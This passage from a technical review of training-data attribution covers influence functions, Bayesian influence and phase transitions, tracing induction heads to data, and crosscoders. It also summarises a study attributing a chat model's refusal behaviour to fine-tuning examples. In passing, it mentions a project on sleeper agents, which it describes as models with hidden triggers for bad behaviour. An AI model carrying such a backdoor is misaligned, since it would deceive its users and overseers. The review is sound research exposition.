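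$$\text{BIF}(i,j)=\mathbb{E}[\ell_i]\,\mathbb{E}[\ell_j]-\mathbb{E}[\ell_i\ell_j]=-\operatorname{Cov}(\ell_i,\ell_j)$$

The BIF of example $i$ on example $j$ is the negative covariance of their losses. When it is negative, putting more weight on $i$ lowers the loss on $j$. The definition also applies to examples that training has not reached yet, and the BIF then estimates the effect of introducing them.

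Nobody can calculate these averages exactly for a neural network, so researchers sample weights with stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics. Starting from the checkpoint, each step is

$$\theta_{s+1}=\theta_s-\frac{h}{2}\left(\frac{N\beta}{m}\sum_{k\in B_s}\nabla\ell_k(\theta_s)+\gamma(\theta_s-\theta_t)\right)+\text{noise}$$

where $h$ is the step size, $B_s$ is a random batch of $m$ examples, and $\beta$ sets how much the training loss counts. The gradient lowers the loss, the $\gamma$ term pulls the weights back towards the checkpoint, and the noise, which has variance $h$, makes the samples spread out. The researchers record both losses at every step and calculate their covariance at the end. Lee and colleagues used a version that adapts the step size for each weight. For a Pythia model with 14 million weights, they ran four chains of 200 steps from each checkpoint.

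The BIF avoids the Hessian but depends on good sampling. In tests on a small image classifier, Kreer and colleagues found that it predicted the results of retraining about as well as EK-FAC but took about five times as long. On larger Pythia models, it was much faster than EK-FAC for a small set of texts, but checking the scores by retraining would have taken too much compute. It did worse than EK-FAC at predicting the results of fine-tuning a 14-million-weight Pythia model, the same size that Lee and colleagues studied. Kreer and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of sampling in language models. They also lack a rigorous way to choose $\beta$ and $\gamma$, which partly define what the method measures.

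### How a transition can reverse an example's effect

In a statistical model with a single best set of weights, more data gradually narrows the range of plausible weights around it. Neural networks have many equally good sets of weights and many directions in which changing the weights barely affects the loss. Singular learning theory predicts that such models can learn in distinct stages, separated by comparatively fast changes in what the network computes. This pattern is called stagewise development.

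The theory divides the possible weights into regions called phases, each containing a different kind of solution. After $n$ examples, phase $W$ has a free energy of approximately

$$F_n(W)\approx n\,L_n(W)+\lambda(W)\log n$$

where $L_n(W)$ is the lowest average loss in the phase and $\lambda(W)$ is its local learning coefficient. The probability of a phase is proportional to $e^{-F_n(W)}$. Comparing two phases gives Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues' formula, in which a simple solution can lead at first and a more complex one can win later. The probability may move from one to the other quickly. If two phases have the same lowest loss, as they could with an ambiguous training set, smaller terms in the formula can produce a switch to a less complex phase.

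During a switch, both phases have substantial probability. Call the old phase $U$ and the new one $V$, with probabilities $\pi_U$ and $\pi_V$. Let $\mu_{i,U}$ be the average loss on example $i$ in phase $U$, and so on. The covariance then has a within-phase part and a between-phase part:

$$\operatorname{Cov}(\ell_i,\ell_j)=\underbrace{\pi_U\operatorname{Cov}_U+\pi_V\operatorname{Cov}_V}_{\text{within phases}}+\underbrace{\pi_U\pi_V(\mu_{i,U}-\mu_{i,V})(\mu_{j,U}-\mu_{j,V})}_{\text{between phases}}$$

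Some invented numbers show how this can reverse the sign. Suppose the average loss on example $i$ is 3.0 in the old phase and 1.0 in the new one, while the loss on example $j$ is 1.5 in the old phase and 2.5 in the new one. If the phases are equally likely, the between-phase covariance is

$$0.5\times0.5\times(3.0-1.0)\times(1.5-2.5)=-0.5$$

If the covariance within each phase is +0.1, the total covariance is −0.4 and the BIF is +0.4. Example $i$ would help example $j$ within either phase, but it harms $j$ overall because more weight on $i$ makes the new phase more likely, and the new phase is worse for $j$. The table shows the same two examples throughout the transition.

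| Probability of the old phase | Between-phase covariance | Total covariance | BIF | Effect of $i$ on $j$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | −0.02 | +0.08 | −0.08 | Helps |
| 90% | −0.18 | −0.08 | +0.08 | Harms |
| 50% | −0.50 | −0.40 | +0.40 | Harms most |
| 10% | −0.18 | −0.08 | +0.08 | Harms |
| 1% | −0.02 | +0.08 | −0.08 | Helps |

Lee and colleagues predict from this formula that an example's influence can change sign during training and may peak at a transition, especially for examples on which the two phases differ most. A peak in influence could therefore help researchers find a transition and the data that characterises it.

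The argument is about Bayesian learning, and Lee and colleagues call its link to gradient descent the main theoretical gap in their work. They use the theory to suggest what to look for in networks trained by gradient descent, so evidence about those networks has to come from experiments.

### Animals and plants

The first experiments used a two-layer linear network that learned to predict 15 features of each of eight living things, such as a dog, a sparrow and a pine. Its inputs only identified the item. Networks like this learn broad distinctions first, and this one learned to separate animals from plants, then mammals from birds, and finally dogs from cats.

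The order follows from a known formula for how such networks learn. If a distinction has strength $s_k$ in the data, its strength in the network at time $t$ is

$$g_k(t)=\frac{s_k\,e^{2s_kt/\tau}}{e^{2s_kt/\tau}-1+s_k/g_k(0)}$$

This is an S-shaped curve that rises from a small initial value $g_k(0)$ to $s_k$. A distinction twice as strong takes roughly half as long to learn. Lee and colleagues used the formula to calculate how extra weight on one item would affect the loss on another, and found that this effect depends on $g_k(t)$ and therefore on time.

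While the network is learning to separate animals from plants, the dog example helps it learn about the sparrow because both are animals. When the network begins to separate mammals from birds, the dog example interferes with learning about the sparrow. The BIF measurements showed the same reversal, and they peaked when the network's representations of the two groups separated.

Lee and colleagues then retrained the network without the dog, and the resulting differences in loss followed a similar pattern throughout training. The published curves use the sampling settings that correlated best with this retraining test, which weakens the agreement as support for the BIF. But the calculation from the formula also agreed, as did damped classical influence functions computed at successive checkpoints. So in this network, detecting the reversal depended more on measuring influence repeatedly than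 on using the Bayesian method.

Lee and colleagues also removed the dog for only 100 epochs at a time, starting at different points in a run. Removing it at around epoch 3,000 harmed learning about the cat the most, while removing it at around epoch 6,000 helped the most. The sparrow's most sensitive period came earlier. These times matched the peaks in the BIF. However, the researchers measured the losses only during the 100 epochs of removal, so the experiment shows when removing the dog has the largest immediate effect, but not whether removing it then changes the final network.

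### Brackets and repeated words

Lee and colleagues next measured influence between individual tokens in Pythia models. They sorted tokens into six classes, including opening brackets, closing brackets, word endings and induction patterns, in which a pair of tokens repeats. They then averaged the influence between classes at successive checkpoints.

Opening and closing brackets helped each other very early in training, but soon began to harm each other as the model learned to tell them apart. Influence between induction tokens strengthened from about step 128 to about step 30,000, then weakened. Earlier research found a similar rise and decline in the induction circuit of Pythia models. These curves fit the theory, but nobody checked them by retraining, and changes in sampling quality between checkpoints could also affect them.

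Lee and colleagues tested a causal claim in a further experiment. They trained a transformer with 3 million weights for 15,000 steps and multiplied the loss on induction tokens by four for a single period of 500 steps. All the runs had the same initial weights and data order, and differed only in when this period occurred.

| When the induction tokens had extra weight | Effect on the induction heads |
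|---|---|
| Well before step 2,000 | They formed late or did not form reliably |
| Steps 2,000–2,500 | Little change, though they stayed strong for longer |
| Steps 4,000–4,500 or 5,000–5,500 | They formed sooner |

Without any extra weight, the heads formed at about step 7,000. With extra weight in the later periods, they formed as early as step 5,000. The BIF in the unaltered run predicted this pattern, since the extra weight helped when the BIF between induction tokens was falling quickly and did harm when it was higher. This is the strongest evidence in the paper that the same kind of data can have opposite effects at different times. The paper doesn't report repeating the comparison with other random seeds, so the exact times may be specific to this model.

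The reversals are a problem for methods that add up an example's effects. Suppose a sentence lowers the loss on a test question by 0.3 early in training and raises it by 0.3 later. The total is zero, the same as for a sentence that never had any effect. As Lee and colleagues acknowledge, the total may still be correct for predicting the final loss. But it is misleading as a measure of which data drove a particular stage of learning.

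The BIF estimates how sensitive one checkpoint is to an example, but it doesn't follow the effect through later training. Researchers could use it to find when a preference seems to form, but they would still need retraining or unrolling to show that the data from that period had a lasting effect.

### The same arithmetic after code or web text

In *MathaMAGICal*, Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026) compared two transformers with 86 million weights each. One trained first on 300 million tokens of web text and the other on the same amount of computer code. Neither corpus included the arithmetic exercises, and neither model could yet solve any of the 200 test problems. Both then trained for 800 steps on identical arithmetic data.

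The arithmetic data included single operations and several kinds of two-step problem, such as multiplying and then adding. It never included adding and then multiplying, which every test problem required. One test problem adds 45 to 7 and then multiplies the result by 3. After the arithmetic training, the model first trained on code solved 130 of the 200 test problems, while the model first trained on web text solved 26.

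The two models therefore learned different amounts from the same arithmetic examples. Web text may have delayed the skill more than it prevented it. In later continuations of 600 steps, with random data removed, the web-text model reached an average of 129.5 and the code model 160.5. The result shows that earlier training can change how quickly a model learns from later data. This is weaker evidence of a learned bias than a test with an ambiguous training set would provide, because it doesn't identify a preference between two particular rules.

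Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues then tested whether MAGIC could attribute these abilities to training data. It could not do this across the whole run of a separate 86-million-weight model, which trained on web text and arithmetic together for 30,518 steps. The derivative grew by 0.4% to 0.5% per step as MAGIC carried it backwards, and 44.7% of the scores became too large for the computer to represent or were otherwise undefined. Limiting this growth produced finite scores, but they hardly predicted the results of retraining (LDS values of 0.22 and 0.17).

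Short periods worked much better. The table shows four periods of 100 steps each from the training of a model with 152 million weights, which also trained on web text and arithmetic together. The last three columns show each kind of data's share of the most helpful 5% of text blocks, divided by its share of all the data, so chance would give a value of 1. Worked examples solve a problem step by step in the same format as the test, and primitive facts are single calculations such as "88 × 2 = 176".

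| Problems solved at the start | Median LDS | Worked examples | Primitive facts | Web text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 200 | 0.99 | 2.83 | 2.13 | 0.22 |
| 17 of 200 | 0.86 | 2.64 | 2.14 | 0.16 |
| 89 of 200 | 0.99 | 2.10 | 2.40 | 0.21 |
| 174 of 200 | 0.99 | 1.44 | 1.63 | 0.77 |

The predictions were least accurate when the skill was first appearing, although they were still good. Worked examples were most prominent before the model could solve any test problems, and primitive facts were most prominent as the skill was forming. But both were almost equally common among the most harmful 5% of blocks. A high share in the table therefore means that the model was sensitive to that kind of data, not that the data helped on average.

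The scores of individual blocks were also specific to one run. There was almost no correlation between the rankings of the same blocks (−0.01 to 0.09) when the random seed, batch size or optimiser changed. The shares of each kind of data were much more stable. A researcher looking for the source of a bias could therefore learn something general from a category of examples, even if the highest-scoring example was important in only one run.

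### Removing whole categories

To find out which data was helpful overall, Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues continued training the 152-million-weight model from the point where it could solve 17 problems. In each run, they removed 3,200 of the 25,600 blocks and trained on the rest for eight epochs. The table gives averages over three seeds.

| Data removed | Problems solved out of 200 |
|---|---|
| Random blocks | 148 |
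| All worked examples | 0 |
| All primitive facts | 126 |
| All arithmetic written as code | 139 |
| All arithmetic in ordinary words | 144 |
| A quarter of the web text | 163 |

The four kinds of arithmetic ranked in the same order as in the attribution scores for the period that began at 17 problems. With only four categories, this would happen by chance one time in 24. Removing web text also raised the share of arithmetic in the remaining data from 50% to 57%, so the resulting gain is hard to interpret. The collapse without worked examples is also ambiguous, because those examples taught the format of the test as well as the arithmetic, and the model may have lost the ability to answer in that format.

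The models' dependence on format is a serious limitation of these experiments. The arithmetic-trained models solved up to 99% of one set of problems in a familiar notation, but at most 2% of the same problems in English. They also failed on numbers outside their training range. Most of the attribution tests used a single seed, and the researchers could not compare MAGIC with SOURCE because SOURCE exceeded their computing budget.

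Removing data from the arithmetic training of the two 86-million-weight models gave similar results. Neither model solved any test problems without worked examples. Removing arithmetic written as code did not reduce either model's performance more than removing random blocks did, so the advantage of starting with code does not seem to have depended on more code in the arithmetic training.

MAGIC's predictions for these two models were almost perfect, with LDS values of 0.995 and 0.996. But each attribution covered only 25 steps of the arithmetic training, and the difference between the models came from the hundreds of millions of pretraining tokens before it. The researchers knew this only because they had chosen the pretraining data themselves.

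## Can a feature or circuit be traced to the data that formed it?

The attribution methods described so far explain a network's outputs, such as its loss on a test sentence. Researchers can also use attribution to study one part of a network, such as a neuron or an attention head, which could help explain learned biases. For example, if a bias towards the main-auxiliary rule depends on an existing feature for the main clause's verb, the data that built the feature contributed indirectly to the bias.

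### Recording every change to the weights

The most literal approach is to record how each training example changes each weight. Researchers did this in 2023 for small three-layer language models trained on Wikipedia articles. For every example in every batch, they stored the change it made to each weight outside the embedding layers, which translate between words and activations. This took about 882 gigabytes of storage.

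Most of the changes were noise, so the researchers kept only the 1,000 largest at each step. For each weight, they collected the texts behind its large changes and looked for words that were unusually common in them. The texts for one weight contained many sports words, such as "finals" and "scoring". Weights from the same neuron often appeared together, so the researchers began analysing whole neurons.

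They then switched off a neuron and checked which predictions changed. The word "war" was common in the training texts that shaped one neuron in the last layer. Of the places where the model predicted "war" with the neuron on, off or both, switching it off changed the prediction in 56%. The change was usually from another word to "war", so the neuron had apparently been suppressing that prediction. Its activations on "war" looked much like those of its neighbours, so searching the finished model's activations would not have singled it out.

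The method linked 23 neurons to particular words, about 2% of the neurons in the network's feed-forward layers. None were in the first two layers, and the researchers could not connect the recorded changes in attention heads to anything the heads did. Even the successful cases were imprecise. Switching off the "war" neuron also changed 56% of the "brigade" predictions, although the method had not flagged that word. The test showed only what the neuron did in the finished model. To show that the texts about war had given the neuron this role, the researchers would have had to retrain the model without them.

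Storage is one obstacle to using the method on larger models. The researchers estimated that a model the size of GPT-3 would need 490 exabytes before compression, roughly half a billion times what their own run needed. A more basic problem is that a feature can be spread thinly over many neurons. Training might then build it through many small changes, and a search for the largest changes would miss it.

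Robert Krzyzanowski, an independent researcher, asked for a small grant on Manifund, a funding website, to extend the work to induction heads and other circuits. He had already reproduced the formation of induction heads and had unpublished results on attention. Hubinger, who had mentored him, funded the request. Krzyzanowski then reported an unspecified engineering bottleneck. In 2024 he planned to spend the money on a related project about sleeper agents, which are models with a hidden trigger for bad behaviour.

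### Scoring examples for one attention head

In *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, Chen, Luo and Pan (2026) choose a component whose function is already known and use an influence function to estimate which training examples strengthened it. This avoids storing every update.

The first step is to find the component and when it forms. For induction heads, the researchers generated a random sequence of eight to 20 tokens and repeated it once. In the second copy, an induction head should attend to the token that followed the current token in the first copy. The head's score is its average attention to that position, on a scale from 0 to 1. As the head forms, its score rises from about 0.1 to between 0.4 and 0.5.

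The second step is to measure what the head contributes to the output. On random text with repetitions, the researchers found the token that had followed the current token last time and calculated how much the head directly raised its score. Call this measure $f_h$, and let $\theta_h$ stand for the head's own weights. The influence of training example $z$ on the head is then

$$I_h(z)=-\nabla_{\theta_h}f_h^\top H_h^{-1}\,\nabla_{\theta_h}L(z)$$

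where $H_h$ is the curvature of the training loss with respect to the head's weights, approximated with EK-FAC. This is the ordinary influence function with two substitutions. The head's weights replace the weights of the whole network, and $f_h$ replaces the loss on a test example. The minus sign appears because the formula describes giving an example more weight instead of removing it, so a positive score means that the example strengthens the head.

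The choice of $f_h$ affects which examples the method finds. Some of a head's weights determine which tokens it attends to, and others determine what it copies from them. When the researchers measured only which tokens the head attended to, the examples they found sped up its formation less.

The researchers also studied previous-token heads, which attend to the token just before the current one and copy information from it that induction heads rely on. For these heads, $f_h$ is the average attention to the previous token in random text, and $\theta_h$ includes only the weights that determine where the head attends.

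### Deleting and duplicating the chosen examples

The final step is a retraining test. Chen, Luo and Pan trained four Pythia models from scratch because the published checkpoints were too far apart to show the heads forming. They scored every example from a limited range of training steps and chose roughly the highest-scoring tenth. The table gives the settings for induction heads.

| Model size (weights) | Steps searched | Examples scored | Examples chosen |
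|---|---|---|---|
| 14 million | 1,000–1,999 | 1,024,000 | 100,000 |
| 31 million | 0–1,199 | 1,228,800 | 120,000 |
| 70 million | 0–999 | 1,024,000 | 100,000 |
| 160 million | 0–799 | 819,200 | 80,000 for deletion, 100,000 for duplication |

The paper describes these selections as at most 10% of the examples, although the 100,000 duplicates for the largest model come to about 12%. To delete an example, the researchers discarded its gradient and left the order of the data unchanged. To duplicate examples, they inserted copies around the time the head was forming.

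Deletion delayed or weakened the heads in all four models, while deleting random examples had little effect. Duplication made the heads form sooner than inserting random examples did. The researchers repeated part of the analysis, this time measuring how much the correct token's score fell when they switched the head off, and found the same pattern. This check matters because a head can attend to the right place without helping the prediction.

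This is stronger evidence than a high influence score alone, since influence functions often fail to predict the results of retraining. But it tests whether the method can choose a useful group of 100,000 examples, not whether the score of any single example is accurate.

### Why repetitive text helps

The highest-scoring examples for the smallest model included many that were not ordinary prose, such as XML files, LaTeX (a markup language for mathematical documents), program code, database records and apparently meaningless strings like "AczgAczgAczg". These examples all contain a sequence that appears again later in the same text. A network can better predict such text by finding the earlier occurrence and copying what came next, which is what an induction head does.

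The examples chosen by influence worked better than comparison examples with the same repeated pairs and triples of tokens, even after controlling for how predictable the text was and where it came from. This suggests that repetition of short word sequences alone does not explain their effect.

In the 14-million-weight model, the examples with the highest scores for one induction head also had high scores for the other induction heads, about ten times higher than for most of the remaining heads. Deleting or duplicating these examples affected the other induction heads too. This suggests that the method found data for the copying mechanism in general rather than for a single head.

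The researchers then tried to produce such data artificially. They gave DeepSeek-V3, a large language model, the 2,000 highest-scoring examples from the smallest model. DeepSeek-V3 extracted about 900 patterns and wrote programs to generate new text from them. The table shows the induction score at the end of the training interval, with and without the generated text.

| Model trained | Source of the patterns | Score without generated text | Score with it | Increase |
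|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 million | 14 million | 0.432 | 0.485 | 12.3% |
| 31 million | 14 million | 0.472 | 0.523 | 10.8% |
| 70 million | 14 million | 0.304 | 0.352 | 15.8% |
| 160 million | 14 million | 0.508 | 0.558 | 9.8% |
| 160 million | 160 million | 0.508 | 0.521 | 2.6% |

The patterns from the smallest model worked better in the largest model than the largest model's own patterns did. If this held more widely, researchers could use a small model to find influential data and apply the results to a large one. But the table compares single scores at one point in training, so part of the increase may only reflect an earlier start.

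The variety of the examples also mattered. In the 14-million-weight model, up to 50,000 generated examples worked better than the same number of natural ones, but at 100,000 the natural examples worked better. Chen, Luo and Pan suggest that the generated text had run out of new patterns. In their grammar experiments, Qin and colleagues also found that a network needed many different sentence structures to learn a general rule.

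### Faster formation, similar outcome

The heads eventually reached similar scores whether the researchers deleted or duplicated the influential examples. These examples therefore affected when the heads formed more than how strong they became.

In another test, the researchers discarded the gradients of a random 95% of examples during training, and the induction score still rose. Chen, Luo and Pan conclude that induction heads form through steady accumulation. In their account, almost all text adds some pressure to form these heads, repetitive text adds more, and a head appears once the total pressure is large enough.

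Discarding most of a batch may not shrink the updates in proportion, because optimisers such as AdamW rescale them, so the 95% test is less direct than it looks. Its result still makes it very unlikely that a few special documents are necessary.

It may be misleading to ask which examples were responsible for an induction head. The top 10% of examples account for up to half of the total positive influence, yet when they were left out, the rest of the data produced a similar head. These examples speed up the head's formation, but other examples can replace them. An attribution score cannot distinguish examples that only speed up formation from examples the head needs in order to form, and neither can a retraining test that stops too early.

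A learned bias might behave differently from an induction head. Induction heads help with so much text that the pressure to learn them persists throughout training. When two rules fit an ambiguous training set, whichever develops first may remove most of the pressure to learn the other. The final bias could then depend on which rule the network learns faster. In the BERT experiments that temporarily penalized syntactic attention, the timing of the penalty affected the finished model, so early differences don't always disappear.

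A network can also have a circuit without preferring to use it, as Warstadt and colleagues showed for grammatical features. The data that helps form an induction head may not be the data that makes a network copy from context when another rule would fit equally well. One could test this by fine-tuning the altered Pythia models on examples that both copying and another rule explain, then checking which rule each model learned.

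### Does it matter when the examples appear?

Chen, Luo and Pan found that influential examples were spread evenly across the steps they searched, even though the head appeared abruptly. This seems to conflict with the experiment by Lee, Smith and colleagues, in which extra weight on repeated tokens delayed induction heads when applied early in training but sped up their formation when applied later.

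The two results concern different questions. An even spread shows where the useful examples are in the training data. Developers normally shuffle pretraining text, so an early batch should contain about as much LaTeX and XML as a late one. But a network may not learn equally well from the same file early and late in training.

A second experiment in *Mechanistic Data Attribution* is easy to misread in the same way. It varied which part of training the influential examples came from, but not when the model saw them. In the smallest model, the researchers replaced the influential examples in steps 1,400–1,500 with influential examples from steps 1,000–1,100, 1,300–1,400 or 1,900–2,000, so the model saw all the replacements during the same 100 steps. Replacements from all three ranges worked better than random ones. Lee and colleagues instead varied when the model saw the examples and kept their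 source constant.

The researchers varied the schedule only by spreading natural examples over steps 900–1,400, which worked better than inserting them all just after step 900. This shows that the way examples are presented matters, but it doesn't test whether they have a different effect early in training than late. A direct test would insert the same 100,000 examples at several widely separated times, including well before the head normally begins to form.

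### Induction heads and in-context learning

In-context learning is a model's ability to use earlier text in its input to improve later predictions, without changing its weights. In 2022, Olsson and colleagues proposed that induction heads are an important mechanism behind it. According to Chen, Luo and Pan, most of the evidence since then has been observational.

Their retraining runs allowed a more direct test. They used a measure from Olsson and colleagues:

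$$\text{ICL score}=L_{500}-\frac{1}{50}\sum_{k=1}^{50}L_k$$

where $L_k$ is the average loss on the $k$th token of a passage. If a model uses context well, its loss is lower late in the passage, so a more negative score is better. When the researchers deleted influential examples, both the induction heads and in-context learning became weaker. When they duplicated the examples, both improved.

This supports the proposed link but doesn't prove that the heads caused the change. The intervention acted on the data, and repetitive documents could also teach a network to use distant context without induction heads. The researchers concede that unmeasured factors may have contributed. They also cite Crosbie and Shutova, who switched off induction heads in trained models and found that the models got worse at learning from a few examples in a prompt. That experiment acts on the heads directly, so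 the two kinds of evidence are more convincing together.

### What the head's score leaves out

A training example can help an induction head indirectly, by improving the previous-token head that supplies its input. The influence formula uses only the induction head's own weights, so it leaves out this indirect effect. Chen, Luo and Pan considered adding up influence along the whole path, but found that this mixed direct and indirect effects and added noise. They traced individual heads to data, not the complete circuit.

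The limited search period makes this problem worse. In the smallest model, the researchers looked for the sources of the previous-token head in steps 0–1,199 and those of the induction head in steps 1,000–1,999. Much of the data that prepared the way for the induction head would have come before step 1,000. The researchers chose a single period for each head to limit computation, so they couldn't study later changes or influences that take a long time to appear.

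A role can also move from one head to another. In the 160-million-weight model, one head's induction score was 0.26 lower after an intervention, while other heads became stronger. A researcher who followed only the first head might wrongly conclude that the data had removed the mechanism, when other heads had taken it over. In the 14-million-weight model, the differences were smaller and mostly in the same direction.

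The largest model in the retraining tests had 160 million weights. The researchers also computed scores for two OLMo-2 models, with 1 billion and 7 billion weights. The highest-scoring examples for these models included lists of search phrases, monthly figures and fragments of web-page code. They suggest that larger models may respond to more abstract kinds of repetition. Finding these examples took 384 GPU-hours for the 7-billion-weight model, compared with 11.6 for the smallest Pythia model. Retraining models of that size would have taken too much compute, so nobody has checked whether these examples affect how the OLMo-2 models form induction heads.

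### From a known circuit to a refusal policy

For many behaviours, nobody knows which circuit to study. In place of a circuit, *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* (Habibi, Lee and Seif El-Nasr, 2026) uses a simple formula fitted to predict a behaviour from a model's features, then estimates how each fine-tuning example would change the formula.

Their features come from a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to rewrite a model's activations as a combination of a few active features chosen from a large set. They selected 75 features that responded differently to harmful and harmless requests in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small chat model. If $X$ contains the features' activations on a set of prompts and $Y$ the log-probability that the model begins its answer with "I can't", the formula's coefficients are

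$$W=(X^\top X+\lambda I)^{-1}X^\top Y$$

where $\lambda$ keeps the coefficients from becoming too large. A positive coefficient means that the feature predicts refusal. For each of 200 fine-tuning examples, the researchers took one training step and measured how $X$ and $Y$ changed. They could then estimate how much of the change in $W$ came from a different internal representation of the prompts and how much from a different tendency to refuse.

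One training example taught the model to refuse a request for a story about murdering a warthog. As expected, it strengthened the link between refusal and a feature for violent scenes, but it also strengthened the link between refusal and a feature related to religious and ethnic groups. Such side effects are relevant to learned biases because an example about one topic may change how the model responds to another.

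However, the formula predicts refusal poorly. On harmful and harmless prompts together, it predicted 69.6% of the model's decisions correctly, while always giving the more common answer would have been right on 68.0%. On a balanced set of harmful prompts, it predicted 63.9% correctly, compared with 50% for always giving the same answer. An example could also change refusal in ways that the 75 features don't capture.

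As a practical test, Habibi and colleagues removed examples that seemed to have unwanted effects and fine-tuned the model again. An automated judge then graded the model's answers to 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts.

| Fine-tuning data | Overall accuracy | Harmful prompts refused | Refusals that were to harmful prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.0% | 74% | 94.9% |
| All 200 examples | 79.5% | 97% | 71.9% |
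| Examples removed by a numerical rule | 80.0% | 96% | 72.7% |
| Examples removed after human review | 84.0% | 96% | 77.4% |

Human review improved accuracy by 4.5 percentage points over using all the examples (nine more correct decisions out of 200). The numerical rule added only one correct decision. Both versions refused more harmful requests than the original model but were less accurate overall. The experiment used one random seed and had no control that removed the same number of examples at random, so the gain may have come from the size or balance of the smaller dataset rather than from the attribution method.

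### How a component responds to a change in the data

Baker, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Structural Inference*, ask how a component of a trained model would respond to a small change in the data distribution, such as a little more code. They call this response a susceptibility. It resembles the Bayesian influence function, except that a measure of one component replaces the loss on one of the two examples:

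$$\chi_C(x,y)=-\operatorname{Cov}\left(\phi_C,\ \ell_{xy}-L\right)$$

In this formula, $\ell_{xy}$ is the loss on token $y$ after context $x$, $L$ is the average loss, and $\phi_C$ is the change in average loss when only the weights of component $C$ vary.

After the researchers subtract the component's average, a negative value means that changes to the component which raise the overall loss also tend to make $y$ less likely, so the component probably helps to predict $y$. A positive value suggests that the component suppresses $y$, perhaps because it makes a different continuation more likely.

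Baker and colleagues calculated these values for the 16 attention heads of a two-layer transformer with 3 million weights, using tokens from several kinds of text, and looked for patterns shared by many tokens and heads. This separated the induction heads from heads that predict common word combinations. A single pattern accounted for 95% of the variation in the first layer and 99% in the second, so finer distinctions depend on the little variation that remains.

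Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, study the same kind of transformer throughout training. They vary one head's weights around a checkpoint and measure how much the loss typically rises. This gives a local learning coefficient for that head alone, which they can calculate on ordinary text or on one kind of text.

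Early in training, the heads had similar values. Their curves then separated, and automatically grouping the curves sorted the heads by function. Two induction heads had almost identical values on general text at the end of training, but one had a much higher value on code. When Wang and colleagues switched that head off, many of the predictions that worsened most involved punctuation and special characters.

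They suggest that code may have shaped this head. The measurement makes this plausible, but a head can be useful for code without having learned its function from code. LaTeX and XML also contain many special characters, and the study of Pythia models found both among the texts that speed up the formation of induction heads. Only training with less code could separate these explanations. Susceptibilities have the same limit as evidence about a component's history, because they describe how the component would respond to a change in the data at one checkpoint.

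### Dividing the change among weights, examples and steps

Eichin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *ExPLAIND*, return to the idea of recording every update, but give it an exact mathematical form that also works for AdamW. For a network trained for $N$ steps, they write its output on input $x$ as

$$f_{\theta_N}(x)=f_{\theta_0}(x)-\sum_s\sum_i\sum_k a_{s,i}(x)\,b_{s,i}(z_k)-R(x)$$

The factor $b_{s,i}(z_k)$ is example $z_k$'s contribution to the change in weight $i$ at step $s$, including what remains in AdamW's running average from earlier steps. The factor $a_{s,i}(x)$ is the output's average sensitivity to that weight during the step, and $R(x)$ is the effect of weight decay. Researchers can add up the terms for one layer, one example or one period of training.

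On three small networks, the sum reproduced all of the trained network's classifications. But contributions that add up exactly to the change do not predict what would happen with different data. In the earlier example, where an estimate moves towards 10, 1, 2 and 3 in turn, the contributions of 5, −2, −0.5 and 0.25 add up to the final value of 2.75. The 10 contributes 5, but its lasting effect is only 0.625.

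Eichin and colleagues acknowledge that their scores are not causal explanations. In their tests, the scores predicted the effects of changing the training data about as well as TracIn and slightly worse than TRAK, another attribution method. The scores for individual weights were more useful because they identified weights that the researchers could remove from a small image classifier without changing its outputs much.

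The researchers also applied the method to grokking in a transformer that learned addition modulo 113. The scores indicated that the middle layers developed a useful representation before the outer layers adapted to it, so the researchers copied the trained attention layer and the next layer into a network whose other weights were random. This network learned the general rule within 200 steps and skipped the usual period of memorisation. The copied layers changed what the network learned from the same data, as one would expect a learned bias to do.

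One study of a language model with 1.7 billion weights used 37 checkpoints and simulated each update with a sampled batch of similar text. Feed-forward layers accounted for most of the early improvement, and attention layers contributed more after about step 60,000. These results show where in the model learning took place, but they cannot identify the original documents that caused it because the batches were simulated.

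### Following features between checkpoints

An attention head keeps the same position in the network throughout training, so researchers can compare it with its earlier versions. Features are harder to follow because the direction that represents a property can change. If researchers train a separate sparse autoencoder on each checkpoint, they still have to work out which features match across checkpoints.

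A crosscoder avoids this by learning one set of features for several checkpoints together, which shows whether a feature is present in all of them or only some. *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training* (Ge et al., 2026) studies how features develop, and *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) applies crosscoders to pairs and triplets of checkpoints, including some from Pythia. Early features often responded to particular tokens, while later ones represented broader grammatical categories, such as nouns formed from verbs. This change continued even after accuracy had stopped improving.

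Crosscoders are less reliable when the checkpoints they compare are far apart in training. When *Crosscoding Through Time* compared such checkpoints, more of the crosscoder's features were never active, and it reconstructed activations slightly less accurately. A feature that seems to appear suddenly may therefore have an earlier version that the crosscoder failed to match to it.

Crosscoders show roughly when a feature appeared but not which data produced it. Researchers could use them to choose a period of training, then score the examples from that period with an influence function for the feature. Chen, Luo and Pan tried the scoring step on two features of the 70-million-parameter Pythia model. For a feature that responds to LaTeX, the highest-scoring examples were mathematical formulas, and for one that responds to line breaks, they were texts with many line breaks. These matches are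 plausible, but a simple search for similar text would find them too. Chen, Luo and Pan did not retrain the model without those examples, so it is unclear whether the features would have formed anyway.

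## What can unlearning show about where a learned preference came from?

It costs too much to pretrain a large model again to test every hypothesis about its data, so researchers can instead make the trained model unlearn a body of text and measure which abilities or preferences change. If a model stops favouring the main-auxiliary rule after it unlearns centre-embedded sentences, those sentences are a plausible source of the preference.

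Unlearning gives weaker evidence of where a preference came from if the unlearned model differs from one that never saw the text. The procedure may then have changed the preference in a way that leaving the text out of training would not.

### From one step to many

The simplest form of unlearning, gradient ascent, reverses an ordinary training step and so raises the loss on an example. Starting from the trained weights $\theta_0$, one step on training example $z$ gives

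$$\theta_1=\theta_0+\eta\,\nabla L(z,\theta_0)$$

If the step is small, the loss on a test example $q$ changes by approximately its own gradient times the change in the weights:

$$L(q,\theta_1)-L(q,\theta_0)\approx\nabla L(q,\theta_0)^\top(\theta_1-\theta_0)=\eta\,\nabla L(q,\theta_0)^\top\nabla L(z,\theta_0)$$

This is TracIn's term at the final checkpoint. A positive value means that unlearning $z$ raises the test loss, so $z$ was apparently helping. If the weights instead move by $\tfrac1N H^{-1}\nabla L(z,\theta_0)$, the same calculation gives the influence function. A small unlearning step is therefore another way to compute a familiar attribution score.

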